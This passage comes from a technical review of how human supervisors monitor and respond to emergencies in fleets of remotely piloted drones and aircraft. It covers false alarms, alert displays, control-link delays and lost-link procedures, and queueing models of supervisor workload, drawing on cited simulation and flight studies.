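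where *p* is the probability of a failure on a flight, *s* the share of failures that the predictor catches and *f* the share of healthy flights with a false alarm. Catching every failure would barely change the result, because the false alarms come from the 999,900 healthy flights. For half the alarms to be real, *f* has to be about as small as *p*.

The designer can reduce false alarms by waiting for stronger vibration, but the warning then comes later. The table shows three hypothetical settings for the same predictor, each assumed to still catch 99% of failures.

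| Warning before the failure | False alarms per million flights | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|
| 60 s | 9,999 | 1% |
| 30 s | 1,000 | 9% |
| 10 s | 100 | 50% |

A supervisor of 20 drones that each make 16 flights a day would get about three false alarms a day at the 60-second setting, and about one real alarm a month. At the 10-second setting, false alarms would be as rare as real ones. But a drone that descends at 3 metres per second takes 10 seconds to come down from 30 metres, so the warning would come too late.

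After a hundred false alarms, a supervisor may well finish another task before looking at the next one. Even with a 20-second delay, the 60-second setting would leave more time than the 10-second one. Ignoring alarms would do more harm, because a supervisor who ignores one in five will miss about a fifth of the real ones, however early they come.

The display experiments did not test how people respond after months of false alarms. The closest evidence comes from *Piloted "Well Clear" Performance Evaluation of Detect-and-Avoid Systems with Suggestive Guidance* (Mueller, Santiago and Watza, 2016), in which half of the 16 pilots worked with simulated sensor errors. An intruder flying 500 feet above or below the drone could briefly appear to be within the 450-foot limit, so alerts came and went, and pilots sometimes manoeuvred unnecessarily. The errors made little difference to response times.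 However, these pilots met six to eight aircraft on every flight, so an alert was usually worth their attention, which would not be true if 99% of alarms were false.

### Noticing the aircraft in trouble

Sound alerts helped drivers respond faster, but a remote supervisor may miss them if the control room is noisy or another sound hides them. In an experiment by Graham and Cummings, a continuous sound helped people notice when a drone drifted off course, but it may have drowned out the beeps for drones running late.

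Donmez, Graham and Cummings (2008) tested touch alerts in *Assessing the Impact of Haptic Peripheral Displays for UAV Operators*. Thirteen people, mostly from the researchers' own laboratory, supervised four simulated drones while listening for a word on the radio. A wristband vibrated when a drone left its course, and a vest inflated when one was going to be late for a target. People reacted faster to course deviations when the wristband kept vibrating, with more motors and shorter pauses as the drone drifted further. For late arrivals, a single two-second squeeze worked better than a vest that stayed inflated until they responded. Because both versions used touch, the experiment doesn't show whether people react faster to touch than to sound or a flashing symbol.

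An automated assistant can also direct the supervisor's attention to a problem. In *Human-Autonomy Teaming Assistant to Support Small Uncrewed Aircraft Systems for Wildland Firefighting*, Dulchinos, Pradhan and colleagues had ten certified drone pilots each supervise four simulated drones over a wildfire. In one scenario, a drone's battery drained unusually fast, and in the other, visibility fell for all four drones. The assistant displayed a risk score, sent a chat message when the score changed, and recommended a response once the risk was high enough. Without it, pilots had to notice the problem themselves from the battery and weather information.

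Dulchinos and colleagues found no significant difference in performance, workload, trust or the main measure of situation awareness, but the number of pilots who acted at all differed considerably.

| | With the assistant | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Pilots who acted on the battery problem | 10 of 10 | 2 of 10 |
| Pilots who acted on the loss of visibility | 10 of 10 | 5 of 10 |
| Average time to first command, battery | 43.0 s | 77.5 s |
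| Average time to first command, visibility | 33.5 s | 66.8 s |

Eight pilots acted on the battery problem with the assistant but not without it, and none did the reverse. If the assistant had no effect, a split this one-sided would occur by chance less than 1% of the time. The response times are much weaker evidence because, for the battery problem, they come from five pilots with the assistant and two without, and the averages leave out everyone who never responded.

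The researchers also scripted the assistant's messages to match the events, so it did not have to detect anything itself. An ordinary low-battery alarm might have helped just as much.

Newer displays are meant to make a whole fleet easier to follow. *FleetScape* (Xu, Garcia and colleagues, 2026) uses a headset to show the supervisor a three-dimensional miniature of the buildings and drones. Alerts appear on the miniature and in a status list, some with sound. An early version automatically zoomed in on the selected drone and followed it. Pilots could take control of that drone more quickly but lost track of the others, so the designers made the zoom gentler.

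Six experienced pilots used FleetScape to supervise simulated building inspections, each lasting seven minutes. Their average score on questions about the drones' condition fell from 0.86 with five drones to 0.63 with ten and 0.61 with fifteen. The reported results cover awareness, workload and the area inspected, but not how quickly pilots responded to alerts. They also include no comparison with a conventional display, so they can't show whether FleetScape's miniature helped.

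### Catching up after an interruption

A supervisor who returns from another task has to work out what has changed. In *Assisting Interruption Recovery in Mission Control Operations*, Wan, Scott and Cummings (2007) built a timeline of important events to help with this. Selecting an event showed it again on the map. Twelve participants each commanded a simulated team of drone operators protecting a convoy, and six had the timeline. The researchers interrupted the participants during the mission and measured how long they took to make their first decision afterwards.

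The timeline made no significant difference to recovery time or the quality of decisions. When the decision was complex, people with military experience took an average of 36 seconds with the timeline and 11 seconds without it, but these averages come from two and three people, respectively. Three of the six people with the timeline chose the best option in the complex decision, compared with one of the six without it. A summary could plausibly slow people down while helping them choose better, but this experiment is too small to establish either effect.

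The participants hardly used the timeline. Only two selected events on it, and most relied on their memory of the map or read through the messages they had missed. When a surveillance link failed during one interruption, three of the six people with the timeline still tried to request data over it, although both the timeline and a large status screen showed the failure. Wan and colleagues suggest that the mission may have been too easy to require the tool and that participants may have needed more training. Many participants also thought the timeline repeated information already shown on the larger screens.

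### Choosing a manoeuvre

Among display aids, the best evidence is for traffic displays that show which headings and heights are unsafe. Mueller and colleagues compared four displays, and each of the 16 pilots used all four. The table shows how often the pilots lost well clear, excluding losses they were not responsible for, such as those caused by an intruder's very late turn.

| Display | Help with the manoeuvre | Lost well clear |
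|---|---|---|
| Information only | None beyond the traffic and its alerts | Just under 20% |
| Vector planner | An arrow and a list of heights that change colour to show whether a manoeuvre is safe | About 10% |
| Stratway+ | Bands over the unsafe headings and heights, all in one colour | 6% |
| Omni Bands | The same bands, marked by level of danger | 4% |

Both band displays did significantly better than the information-only display, and pilots responded fastest with the bands. With the vector planner, they had to turn the arrow to test each heading, which took up to 3 to 5 seconds longer on average.

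The bands also let pilots get ready to turn before the alert came, because the red area grew towards the drone's heading as an intruder approached. When the first alert came less than 10 seconds before the predicted loss of well clear, pilots lost well clear in 45% of conflicts even with the three displays that gave guidance, compared with 73% with the information-only display.

*An Evaluation of Detect and Avoid (DAA) Displays for Unmanned Aircraft Systems*, by Fern, Rorie and colleagues, examines which part of the response gets faster, using Santiago and Mueller's first experiment. In that experiment, 12 pilots used basic displays and advanced ones that suggested a manoeuvre and let them test others. The average time from the alert to the final command fell from 41.8 seconds with the basic displays to 34.0 with the advanced ones. (The paper gives the reduction as 13.79 seconds, but its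 averages differ by 7.79.) Pilots did not start entering a manoeuvre significantly sooner with the advanced displays, but once they had started, they finished in 13.2 seconds instead of 22.1, probably because they had fewer options to try.

In Santiago and Mueller's second experiment, pilots responded about 5 seconds faster with suggested manoeuvres, and lost well clear about half as often when they could also test manoeuvres themselves. Neither difference was statistically significant.

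In an experiment by Friedman-Berg and colleagues, which Fern and colleagues summarise, pilots had fewer near mid-air collisions when the display added coloured alerts and lines showing where each aircraft would be in 30 seconds. Adding speeds, climb rates and past tracks brought no further improvement.

In *UAS Pilot Evaluations of Suggestive Guidance on Detect-and-Avoid Displays*, Monk and Roberts found that pilots also clearly preferred the bands to the information-only display. But a pilot who relies on the bands also follows them when they are wrong, as happened with the display fault in the ACAS Xu trial. Mueller and colleagues warn that software often calculates bands as if the aircraft could turn instantly, so a heading that looks safe on the screen can be unsafe by the time the aircraft has turned to it.

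### More time or a faster response

In the head-on encounter with detection at 1 kilometre, the supervisor of a drone that climbs at 1,000 feet per minute has 2.8 seconds to respond, after allowing for link delay. NASA's pilots averaged 2.9 seconds with the command already entered, so many responses would be too late even if the supervisor had almost nothing left to decide.

Detecting the intruder at 2 kilometres adds 11.8 seconds, which gives the supervisor 14.6 seconds. The remote pilots' average response to a warning, 8.5 seconds, is then short enough without any new display. With the delays that Guendel and colleagues assume, about 12% of warning responses would still be too late, and bands or a ready-made command could help with some of those. Earlier detection and predictive alerts give the supervisor more time, while touch signals, event summaries, bands and suggested manoeuvres can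 only reduce the time the supervisor needs.

Neither approach works if a rotor breaks without any earlier sign. A predictor has nothing to detect, and the supervisor's display can't show the failure until the first data about it reach the ground. In the air taxi example, the aircraft would have tilted dangerously before even an instant response could reach it.

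## Measured delays and losses on the control link

The examples so far have allowed one second for data to reach the supervisor and another for a command to reach the aircraft. Many links are much faster, but any link can fail completely.

### A command's round trip

When a supervisor presses "hold", the ground station encodes the order as a short digital message. A ground network carries the message to a mast or satellite station, which transmits it to the aircraft directly or via satellite. A modem on the aircraft passes it to the flight computer, which checks it and sends a confirmation back along the same path. The confirmation shows only that the computer has received the order, so the supervisor has to wait for further data to see whether the aircraft is obeying it.

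RTCA has estimated that such links could achieve one-way delays of 226 milliseconds if terrestrial and 720 if relayed by geostationary satellite, according to Hayashi, Keeler and colleagues in *Effects of Unmanned Aircraft Voice Communication Delay on En Route Air Traffic*. If the delay is the same in both directions, the round trips take 452 and 1,440 milliseconds. A geostationary satellite orbits about 36,000 kilometres above the equator, so a signal needs at least 240 milliseconds to travel up and back down. Encoding, ground networks and processing account for most of the remaining satellite delay.

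Recent flight tests on commercial networks recorded shorter times. In *ReDrone5G*, Mehmood, Ho and colleagues (2026) timed commands and their confirmations over a public 5G network in Türkiye and a private one in Norway. In *A Vertical Look at UAV Connectivity in the Wild*, Chintareddy, Abdullah and colleagues (2026) compared a 4G mobile network with Starlink, whose satellites orbit at about 550 kilometres. They flew a drone carrying equipment for both networks over semi-rural terrain in the US and timed test packets sent to a server.

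| Link | Round trip | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Geostationary satellite | 1,440 ms | Twice RTCA's one-way estimate |
| Terrestrial aviation link | 452 ms | Twice RTCA's one-way estimate |
| 4G, semi-rural | Under 150 ms about 80% of the time | Flights in September and December 2025 |
| Public 5G | 98 ms on average, 150 ms at the 95th percentile | Flights up to 25 m high and 100 m away |
| Private 5G | 67.5 ms on average, 73 ms at the 95th percentile | Flights with no competing users |
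| Starlink | Under 50 ms 95% of the time | Same flights as 4G |

The 5G results come from favourable conditions, and Mehmood and colleagues averaged their measurements over one-second windows, which hides shorter spikes. Such spikes occur when a modem switches to another mast or satellite. Chintareddy and colleagues tested a 4G modem that switched cells 217 times on one hour-long flight. At roughly 90 to 140 metres above the ground, it switched about seven times a minute, three times as often as near the ground, even though the signal was stronger. A drone at that height has a clear view of many masts, so small changes in signal strength can trigger a switch. Just over half the switches shortened the round-trip time, but the worst lengthened it by 275 milliseconds. *Experimental Evaluation of a UAV-Mounted LEO Satellite Backhaul for Emergency Connectivity* (2026) reports similar interruptions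 on Starlink, with spikes of up to 140 milliseconds about every 13 seconds and occasional lost packets.

A supervisor would barely notice delays of this size. In the head-on encounter with detection at 1 kilometre and a climb rate of 1,000 feet per minute, the supervisor would have 4.7 seconds to respond with the public 5G average delay, compared with 2.8 seconds with the assumed two-second delay. That is enough for most remote pilots to approve a command the software has already entered, but far less than the 8.5 seconds they took on average to respond to a warning.

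### Why hand-flying tolerates less delay

A pilot who flies by hand repeatedly looks at the error, corrects it and looks again. With a delayed link, the pilot sees an old error, and the correction arrives later still. Suppose the pilot corrects the heading at a rate proportional to the error on the screen:

*dx/dt = −k·x(t − d)*

Here *x* is the error, *k* is the strength of the correction and *d* is the total delay, including the pilot's reaction time. If *k* times *d* is below about 0.37, the aircraft returns smoothly to its heading. Between 0.37 and 1.57, it overshoots but eventually settles. Above 1.57, each swing is wider than the last.

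If a pilot responds to an error of 10 degrees by turning at 10 degrees per second, *k* is 1. On board, with a reaction time of 0.3 seconds, the product of *k* and the total delay is 0.3, and the correction is smooth. RTCA's terrestrial round trip raises the product to 0.75, so the aircraft overshoots. The geostationary round trip raises it to 1.74, and the pilot's corrections make the swings grow.

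If the pilot corrected about a fifth as strongly, the aircraft wouldn't overshoot even over the satellite link, but a gust would push it much further off course. Gentle corrections don't help if the aircraft is unstable. For the multirotor whose tilt grows 2.7-fold every second, no correction proportional to the tilt can restore balance once the total delay exceeds one second.

The link delays a single high-level command only once. If a remote pilot takes 8.5 seconds to order a new heading, the geostationary round trip brings the total to 9.9 seconds. The autopilot makes the small corrections without any link delay.

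Two studies described in *The Reliability of Remotely Piloted Aircraft System Performance under Aeronautical Communication Uncertainties* (Pang, Kendall and Clarke, 2025) support this difference. In a virtual-reality trial by Thirtyacre, fighter pilots flew simulated one-on-one combat with various delays. Their performance began to suffer above 0.25 seconds and was severely impaired at around 1.25 seconds. Combat is unusually demanding, so these limits would be too strict for level flight. Bulusu and colleagues simulated remotely piloted aircraft arriving at an airport, and found that losses of safe separation became more likely when responses to a controller's instruction took more than 30 seconds, or when more than a fifth of the messages failed to arrive.

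### A million simulated flights with a poor link

Pang and colleagues tested delay and signal loss together by simulating an F-16 fighter that had to pass a series of waypoints in order. An autopilot, rather than a human pilot, steered the aircraft over a link with a one-way delay of 0 to 100 milliseconds. The link was available between 50% and 100% of the time. Whenever it dropped out, the controls returned the aircraft towards straight and level flight. The researchers ran more than 1.1 million simulated flights on each of two routes, choosing the delay and availability at random for each flight.

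The aircraft completed fewer flights as delay increased or link availability fell, and the success rate dropped steeply beyond a point that depended on the route. On the easier route, the success rate was still high at a one-way delay of 80 milliseconds if the link was nearly always available. On the harder one, which required a very tight turn, the aircraft completed the route at delays of 62 and 64 milliseconds, but at 63 milliseconds it circled its last waypoint without reaching it, even though the link never dropped out. Pang and colleagues attribute this to a resonance between the delay and the turn, and expect it to depend heavily on the route and control system.

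A one-way delay of 63 milliseconds means a round trip of 126 milliseconds, which is within the range Mehmood and colleagues measured on public 5G. A link fast enough for a supervisor can therefore be too slow for steering a fast aircraft from the ground, even when software does the steering. A delivery drone would have different limits.

Pang and colleagues also propose a single measure of link quality, which they call communicability:

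*communicability = A × exp(−(1 − A)(m + d))*

where *A* is availability, *m* the time needed to transmit a message and *d* the one-way delay. If the link is always available, the result is 1 whatever the delay, so the link that made the aircraft circle gets a perfect score. An operator would have to check delay separately. The simulation also assumes brief outages, lasting one to two seconds on average, so it represents a link that flickers rather than one that fails for minutes.

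### Delayed voices on a shared radio channel

A remote pilot usually speaks to air traffic control through the aircraft's radio, so the control link delays the pilot's voice as well. Everyone on the frequency has to take turns. If two people transmit at once (a "step-on"), they may block each other and have to repeat their messages.

Hayashi and colleagues tested the effect of voice delay at NASA in 2021 with eight retired controllers and eight remote pilots. Each pair completed six 45-minute runs in which the pilot flew one simulated cargo aircraft through the controller's airspace. The one-way voice delay was 400, 900 or 2,000 milliseconds, in light or heavy traffic. The 400 and 900 millisecond delays represent RTCA's estimates for terrestrial and satellite links, respectively, plus the delay in voice equipment. The 2,000 millisecond delay represents a slow satellite link. Even the shortest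 delay is slightly longer than the 390 milliseconds often taken as the maximum acceptable in US airspace.

Runs with the 2,000-millisecond delay averaged 1.75 more step-ons involving the remote pilot than runs with the 400-millisecond delay. In every run, one aircraft that the controller could not see on radar also set off a corrective alert at the remote pilot's station. The table shows how often the alert became a warning before the pilot resolved the conflict.

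| One-way voice delay | Runs | Alerts that became warnings |
|---|---|---|
| 400 ms | 16 | 2 |
| 900 ms | 16 | 0 |
| 2,000 ms | 16 | 5 |

The researchers found a statistically significant difference between the longest and shortest delays. But there were only seven such alerts, and fewer at 900 milliseconds than at 400, so the size of the effect is very uncertain. The pilots' comments suggest that the delay had this effect because they had to wait longer for a gap on the frequency or repeat a blocked message. In one run, other transmissions blocked both of a pilot's calls, and the pilot had to turn without the controller's approval. A two-second voice delay can therefore postpone a manoeuvre by much more than two seconds.

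In heavy traffic with the longest delay, six of the eight controllers changed how they worked to accommodate the aircraft. Some ignored it when they were busy, while others gave it priority and made other pilots wait. Hayashi and colleagues found no major harm at 400 or 900 milliseconds, but they did not delay commands or traffic data. The staff who played the other pilots also waited more patiently than pilots in busy airspace do, so the real effect is probably larger than the trial showed.

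### How long to wait before declaring the link lost

An aircraft has to tolerate some missing messages before it declares the link lost. On the flights by Chintareddy and colleagues, 29 of 5,159 packets (0.56%) sent over 4G failed to arrive, as did 25 of 3,627 (0.69%) sent over Starlink. Suppose an aircraft expects one message per second and each has an independent 0.56% chance of going missing. If it declared the link lost after a single missing message, it would do so about 20 times an hour. Waiting for two in a row would reduce this to about once in 9 hours, and waiting for three to about once in 1,600 hours.

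In practice, lost messages tend to come in clusters. *A First Look at Starlink In-Flight Performance* (2025) cites research in which moderate rain briefly cut the connection. The wait before declaring the link lost therefore needs to be longer than this calculation suggests, unless designers accept frequent false declarations.

While the aircraft waits to declare the link lost, no command gets through and it hasn't yet started its lost-link procedure. Suppose the link fails just as the delivery drone's camera detects the crane 300 metres ahead. The drone needs 6 of the 15 available seconds to brake, so it must begin within 9 seconds. If it waits 10 seconds before declaring the link lost and stopping by itself, it hits the crane. The software therefore needs a separate deadline for the supervisor's answer, after which it brakes even if it hasn't declared the link lost.

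If the link fails in only one direction, the supervisor may receive data but be unable to send commands, or send commands without seeing their effect. If no confirmation arrives, the aircraft may still have received the command. Repeating "climb 30 metres" could then make the aircraft climb twice, whereas repeating "climb to 100 metres" does no harm.

The wait also affects air traffic controllers. Access 5's *Preliminary Airspace Operations Simulations Findings Report* (2005) describes simulations of high-altitude uncrewed flights in which supervisors from an FAA control centre acted as controllers. A delayed start to the lost-link procedure could surprise them. They needed the aircraft to signal by transponder whenever it stopped responding to their instructions, even briefly. They objected to aircraft turning back and circling in busy airspace, and preferred them to continue along their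 route while trying to reconnect.

The packet losses measured in flight do not show how often a link fails for minutes at a time, because Chintareddy and colleagues collected only about 4.5 hours of flight data. If such an outage occurred on average once in every 100 flight hours, there would be a 96% chance of seeing none in 4.5 hours.

### What the aircraft does by itself

In *Testing Operating Procedures for Large UAS with Detect and Avoid Capabilities*, Bleakley and Sunil describe a typical lost-link procedure. The aircraft changes its transponder code to 7400, which tells controllers that it has lost its link, and flies to a predefined holding point. It circles there to give the link time to recover and, if necessary, starts an approach to land after a set delay. The remote pilot can no longer steer the aircraft, see the traffic around it or use its radio, but can telephone the controller.

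In one simulation, a large uncrewed aircraft lost its link while climbing out of Rotterdam. It changed its transponder code, turned southeast and headed for its holding point at its last approved height of 3,000 feet. About 20 seconds after the loss, the remote pilot telephoned the controller to confirm the procedure. On the way to the holding point, the aircraft came into conflict with a departing Boeing 737, whose pilot had been told to ignore the resolution advisory. The uncrewed aircraft's TCAS issued an advisory to descend, which the aircraft followed automatically before returning to 3,000 feet. The link came back after the aircraft had circled the holding point twice.

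The remote pilot took no part in avoiding the 737. With the link down, the remotely piloted aircraft could respond to traffic only through TCAS, so it would have had no protection against an aircraft without a transponder. The telephone helped the controller predict the remotely piloted aircraft's path. Bleakley and Sunil recommend defining the heights as well as the route in advance to make the path easier to predict, and placing holding points away from the main traffic flows.

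### When the link and the aircraft fail together

A link that works 99% of the time may be available in fewer than 99 of 100 emergencies, because some faults that cause an emergency also disable the link. An electrical failure can cut power to both the motors and the modem, and a fire can damage the wiring of both. The supervisor then loses contact with the aircraft and all information about its condition, and cannot tell from the screen whether only the radio has failed.

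An aircraft's movement in an emergency can also break the link. When Chintareddy and colleagues tilted their Starlink terminal 60 degrees towards the south in a ground test, the round-trip delay rose above 800 milliseconds and almost no data got through. Ordinary banking in flight had no significant effect, but a drone tipping over could lose its satellite link when the supervisor most needs it. They also found that terrain weakened mobile coverage in places close to the ground. A drone making an emergency landing may therefore lose contact on the way down.

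Chintareddy and colleagues suggest using mobile and satellite links together. If each link is unavailable 1% of the time and they fail independently, both are down 0.01% of the time. If a tenth of each link's downtime comes from faults that disable both, such as the failure of a shared power supply, both are down about 0.11% of the time. A second link therefore needs its own power supply and antenna to give most of its benefit. It still cannot help if the flight computer that receives the commands has failed.

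## Queueing models and trials with one supervisor and several aircraft

In the crane example, the alert waited 4 seconds while the supervisor finished a task for another aircraft. That wait depends on how many aircraft the supervisor has and how often each needs attention, and it can exceed the time taken by all the other steps in the response. Queueing theory provides a way to estimate it.

### The single-server queue

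The simplest model treats the supervisor like the only cashier in a shop. Tasks arrive at an average rate λ, and a busy supervisor completes them at an average rate μ. Utilisation, the share of the supervisor's time spent handling tasks, is

*ρ = λ / μ*

Suppose that tasks arrive at random, that the time each one takes follows an exponential distribution, and that the supervisor deals with them in order of arrival. The average wait before the supervisor starts on a task is then

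*W_q = λ / (μ(μ − λ))*

If a task takes 30 seconds on average, μ is 2 per minute. With one new task a minute, the supervisor is busy half the time and the average wait is 30 seconds. With 1.6 tasks a minute, utilisation is 80% and the wait is 2 minutes. With 1.8, the wait is 4.5 minutes, nine times as long as with one task a minute. At 2 tasks a minute, the queue keeps growing.

The wait rises so steeply because tasks arrive in bunches. A supervisor can't work ahead during quiet minutes, and a busy supervisor has few quiet minutes to clear a backlog.

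Some tasks wait much longer than the average. The share that wait longer than a time *t* is

*P = ρ exp(−(μ − λ)t)*

At 80% utilisation in this example, 11% of tasks wait more than five minutes.

### Radio calls for a fleet of air taxis

In *A Queuing Theory Approach to Pilot-Controller Coordination for m:N Operations* (2025), Saephan and Sadler applied this model to a NASA scenario in which one remote pilot makes all the radio calls for 4 to 12 air taxis. The aircraft fly between San José and San Francisco, and a northbound flight needs seven calls, such as requests to depart or to cross an airport's airspace. They simulated 1,000 half-hour periods for each fleet size to find how often the pilot would need to make a call. They took the length of a call, about 14 seconds including the controller's reply, from recordings of an earlier simulator trial with 12 licensed pilots. That trial tested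 only 4 and 12 aircraft, so they interpolated the values for fleet sizes in between.

The last column of the table follows from the formula for long waits.

| Aircraft | Utilisation | Average wait | Calls that wait over a minute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.28 | 5.8 s | 2% |
| 6 | 0.42 | 10.4 s | 4% |
| 8 | 0.55 | 17.5 s | 8% |
| 10 | 0.68 | 29.5 s | 17% |
| 12 | 0.80 | 56.3 s | 34% |

Tripling the number of aircraft makes the average wait almost ten times as long. In one simulated run with 12 aircraft, the pilot handled calls for eleven and a half minutes without a break. The longest such stretch in a run with four aircraft was 59 seconds.

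Saephan and Sadler cite earlier research in which people who controlled several vehicles performed worse when utilisation fell below 40% or rose above 70%. By that standard, 6 to 10 aircraft would be a suitable load, although Saephan and Sadler doubt that the same limits suit every operation. Even within this range, the average wait with ten aircraft is about as long as the whole time budget in the crane example.

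The model assumes that call lengths follow an exponential distribution, but real call lengths vary less than that, so it may overstate the waits. A standard correction multiplies the average wait by *(1 + c²)/2*, where *c* is the standard deviation of call length divided by its mean. With the call lengths recorded in the trial, this reduces the average wait with 12 aircraft from 56 seconds to about 32.

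In another respect, the model is too favourable because it allows no time for the pilot to switch between aircraft, an assumption Saephan and Sadler call unrealistic. If reorienting added 5 seconds to every call, calls to a pilot with 8 aircraft would wait an average of 56 seconds, the same as the table shows for 12 aircraft. With 12 aircraft, calls would arrive faster than the pilot could handle them.

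These are also routine calls, handled in order, whereas a supervisor would not normally make an emergency wait behind a request for landing clearance. If an urgent alert goes to the front of the queue, it waits only for the call in progress. In this model, that wait averages 4 seconds with 4 aircraft and 11 seconds with 12. In the crane example, the longer wait raises the average response from 25 seconds to 32, so the drone would hit the crane. A supervisor who can break off the call avoids most of this delay, but only if they can tell that the alert is urgent before turning to look at it.

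### Trials with one, three and five aircraft

Monk, Rorie and colleagues, in *A Detect and Avoid System in the Context of Multiple-Unmanned Aircraft Systems* (2019), tested how well pilots avoid traffic when they control several aircraft. Fifteen active-duty remote pilots each flew three 40-minute scenarios at NASA, controlling one simulated large drone in one scenario, three in another and five in the third. Every scenario contained six scripted conflicts with other traffic. Between conflicts, the pilots sent the drones to survey points and had to keep them circling there for a set time. The main display showed traffic alerts and guidance for one drone at a time, so a pilot who heard an alert for another drone had to switch to that drone to see the guidance.

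| | 1 drone | 3 drones | 5 drones |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average response to an alert | 12.1 s | 15.0 s | 15.2 s |
| Conflicts in which the drone lost well clear | 0 of 86 | 1 of 90 | 2 of 89 |
| Average time off course after a conflict | 46 s | 60 s | 70 s |
| Average extra time circling a survey point | 16 s | 76 s | 214 s |

The three extra seconds came mainly from events in which two drones had a conflict at once. Pilots usually dealt first with the drone already on the display, which took about 17 seconds. They took 29.9 seconds to respond to the other drone's conflict, compared with 15.1 seconds when an off-screen drone had the only conflict. When only one drone had a conflict, Monk and colleagues found that the number of drones made no significant difference. The delay therefore depended less on fleet size than on whether another drone needed help at the same time, as the queueing model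 would predict.

A response after 29.9 seconds was usually early enough because both conflicts began with corrective alerts, which can come up to 55 seconds before the loss of well clear. Two simultaneous warning alerts would leave much less time. Pilots took about 10 seconds to respond to a warning, so if they handled two in turn, they would send the second command after about 20 seconds. With a 25-second warning, that would leave about 5 seconds for the manoeuvre. Some pilots did not notice the second conflict until it reached the warning level and the alert sounded again.

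A late response caused only one of the three losses of well clear, in a trial with five drones. In the other two, the pilot returned to course too soon. Three losses are too few to show whether the rate rises with the number of aircraft.

Performance fell much more on tasks that no alert prompted. The station made no sound when a conflict was over, so pilots who had turned to another drone were slow to send the first one back to its route. With five drones, they left each one circling for three and a half minutes too long on average. They said three drones was about the most they could comfortably manage. Around 70% said they would accept automatic avoidance for threats that needed immediate action.

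### Waiting because nobody has noticed

The queueing model assumes that the supervisor knows about every task in the queue. Cummings and Mitchell measured what happens when that isn't so. They began with an existing estimate of how many vehicles one person can control:

*number of vehicles = NT / IT + 1*

*NT* is neglect time, the time a vehicle can go without attention before its performance becomes unacceptable, and *IT* is interaction time, the time the operator needs to put it right. If a drone can be left alone for 10 minutes and then needs 1 minute of attention, one person can control 11. Cummings and Mitchell added waiting time, *WT*:

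*number of vehicles = NT / (IT + WT) + 1*

If each drone also waits a minute for attention, the limit falls from 11 to 6.

Twelve people, most of them with military or piloting experience, each supervised four simulated drones on a bombing mission in two half-hour sessions. Drones waited an average of 81.5 seconds while the operator worked on their problem, 35.0 seconds in a queue behind another drone, and 263.7 seconds because the operator, though not busy with another task, had not realised that they needed attention.

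The proportions are more useful than the average times in seconds, because the paper does not make clear whether the averages are per event or per session, and the simulation ran several times faster than real time. Unnoticed problems accounted for 63% of all waiting when the mission needed few changes of plan and 72% when it needed many.

Including the waiting time lowered the estimated number of drones per person by 36% to 67%, depending on the automation. The smallest reduction came with software that armed and fired the weapons itself unless the operator objected within 30 seconds. Users of another version, which highlighted busy periods ahead and suggested changes to the schedule, spent so long trying to perfect the schedule that they lost track of the drones. Only three people used each type of automation, so the exact percentages are very uncertain, but the experiment shows how a drone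 can wait a long time for help even when its supervisor is free.

### Independent emergencies and shared causes

Emergencies are much rarer than radio calls. Suppose that one supervisor has 20 aircraft, that each has an emergency once in 1,000 flight hours on average, and that every emergency takes about five minutes to handle. If emergencies are independent of one another, the chance that one of the other 19 aircraft has an emergency during the first is

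*1 − exp(−19 × (1/1,000) × (5/60)) ≈ 0.16%*

With all 20 aircraft in the air, the supervisor faces an emergency every 50 hours and an overlap about every 31,600 hours, or once every 3.6 years of round-the-clock operation. A company with 100 such supervisors would have an overlap roughly every 13 days.

The queueing formula correctly gives an average wait of half a second for these emergencies, but the average is a poor measure of safety. About 599 in 600 emergencies do not wait at all, and the remaining one waits about five minutes. An aircraft that needed a command within 30 seconds would probably be lost during that wait.

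Independence is the weak point of this calculation. A thunderstorm, interference with satellite navigation or a failure of the mobile network can affect every aircraft in an area within moments. If all 20 need individual attention, the last one waits for all the others:

*longest wait = (N − 1) × handling time*

If the supervisor spends five minutes on each aircraft, the last one waits 95 minutes, and the average wait is 47.5 minutes. Even at 30 seconds per aircraft, the last one waits nine and a half minutes. In the earlier example of lost satellite navigation, a drone's position estimate was wrong by 300 metres after almost three minutes. In that time, a supervisor who needs 30 seconds per drone could send commands to only 5 of the 20.

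Shared causes can account for most of the waiting even when they are rare. Suppose an event affects all 20 aircraft once every 10,000 hours. Each such event makes 19 aircraft wait, while a chance overlap, which happens once every 31,600 hours, makes one wait. Over a long period, shared events delay about 60 times as many aircraft as chance overlaps do.

Colleagues can help far more when emergencies are independent than when one event affects many aircraft at once. If four supervisors share 80 aircraft, one who is free can take a second emergency. But a storm over the whole area leaves each of them with 20 aircraft to deal with, the same as if they worked alone.

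A single command to the whole fleet removes the queue only if it suits every aircraft. An order to hold may keep 20 drones out of a storm but drain all their batteries at the same time, and an order to land may send several to the same site. The supervisor also cannot send a fleet-wide command during a network outage.

### One pilot and 76 delivery drones

A study by Oregon State University and the drone delivery company Wing appears to contradict the idea that more aircraft make supervision harder. In *OSU-Wing PIC Phase I Evaluation* (Adams, Sanchez and colleagues, 2024), six Wing pilots supervised simulated deliveries around Dallas and Fort Worth for two one-hour sessions. The first session had about 30 drones in the air at a time. The second was meant to have 80 to 100 but averaged 76, with about 90 in one week of testing and 62 in the other.

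Software estimated the pilots' workload on a scale of 0 to 100 from sensor recordings of their heart rate, breathing, eye movements, voice and muscle activity. Scores from 20 to 59 count as normal, and the average was about 29 in both sessions. A computer model had predicted 78 with the smaller fleet and 92 with the larger one, both well into overload. The pilots answered over 90% of the questions about the situation correctly.

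Adams and colleagues conclude that their results "debunk" the theory that supervising more aircraft harms performance. The results are good evidence that a pilot can watch many highly automated drones without overload, at least for an hour, but much weaker evidence about emergencies because of the tasks the pilots had to do.

- **One crewed aircraft nearby.** The pilot had to find it on the traffic display, follow it and decide whether to pause new departures. The researchers designed the encounter so that no pause would be necessary.
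- **Two crewed aircraft nearby.** The task was the same, with the second aircraft appearing while the first was still there. Workload was slightly higher with more drones, mostly in the later minutes. The difference was statistically significant but small.
- **Worsening weather.** The pilot had to notice a change in a short text report and pause departures for the whole fleet. Drones already in the air completed their flights by themselves.

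Wing's system also has a "land now" command, but the researchers left it out. No pilot had to choose a manoeuvre for a particular drone or save a failing one, and the study did not measure emergency response times. The weather change affected several drones at once, but the pilot could respond with one command, so no drone had to wait while the pilot dealt with another.

Some pilots were slow to notice even the new weather. In the first session, four of the six had not responded correctly more than two minutes after it appeared, and three still had not after more than five and a half minutes. The researchers partly blame the briefings, because only the later participants were told when to expect an update. The pilots did better in the second session, even with more drones, probably because they had learned to check the weather.

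That improvement may have come from practice, because every pilot supervised the smaller fleet first and the larger one later the same day. Practice could also have hidden an increase in workload. The pilots rated their workload lower in the second session and clicked on the displays about a fifth less often, as people do when a task becomes familiar.

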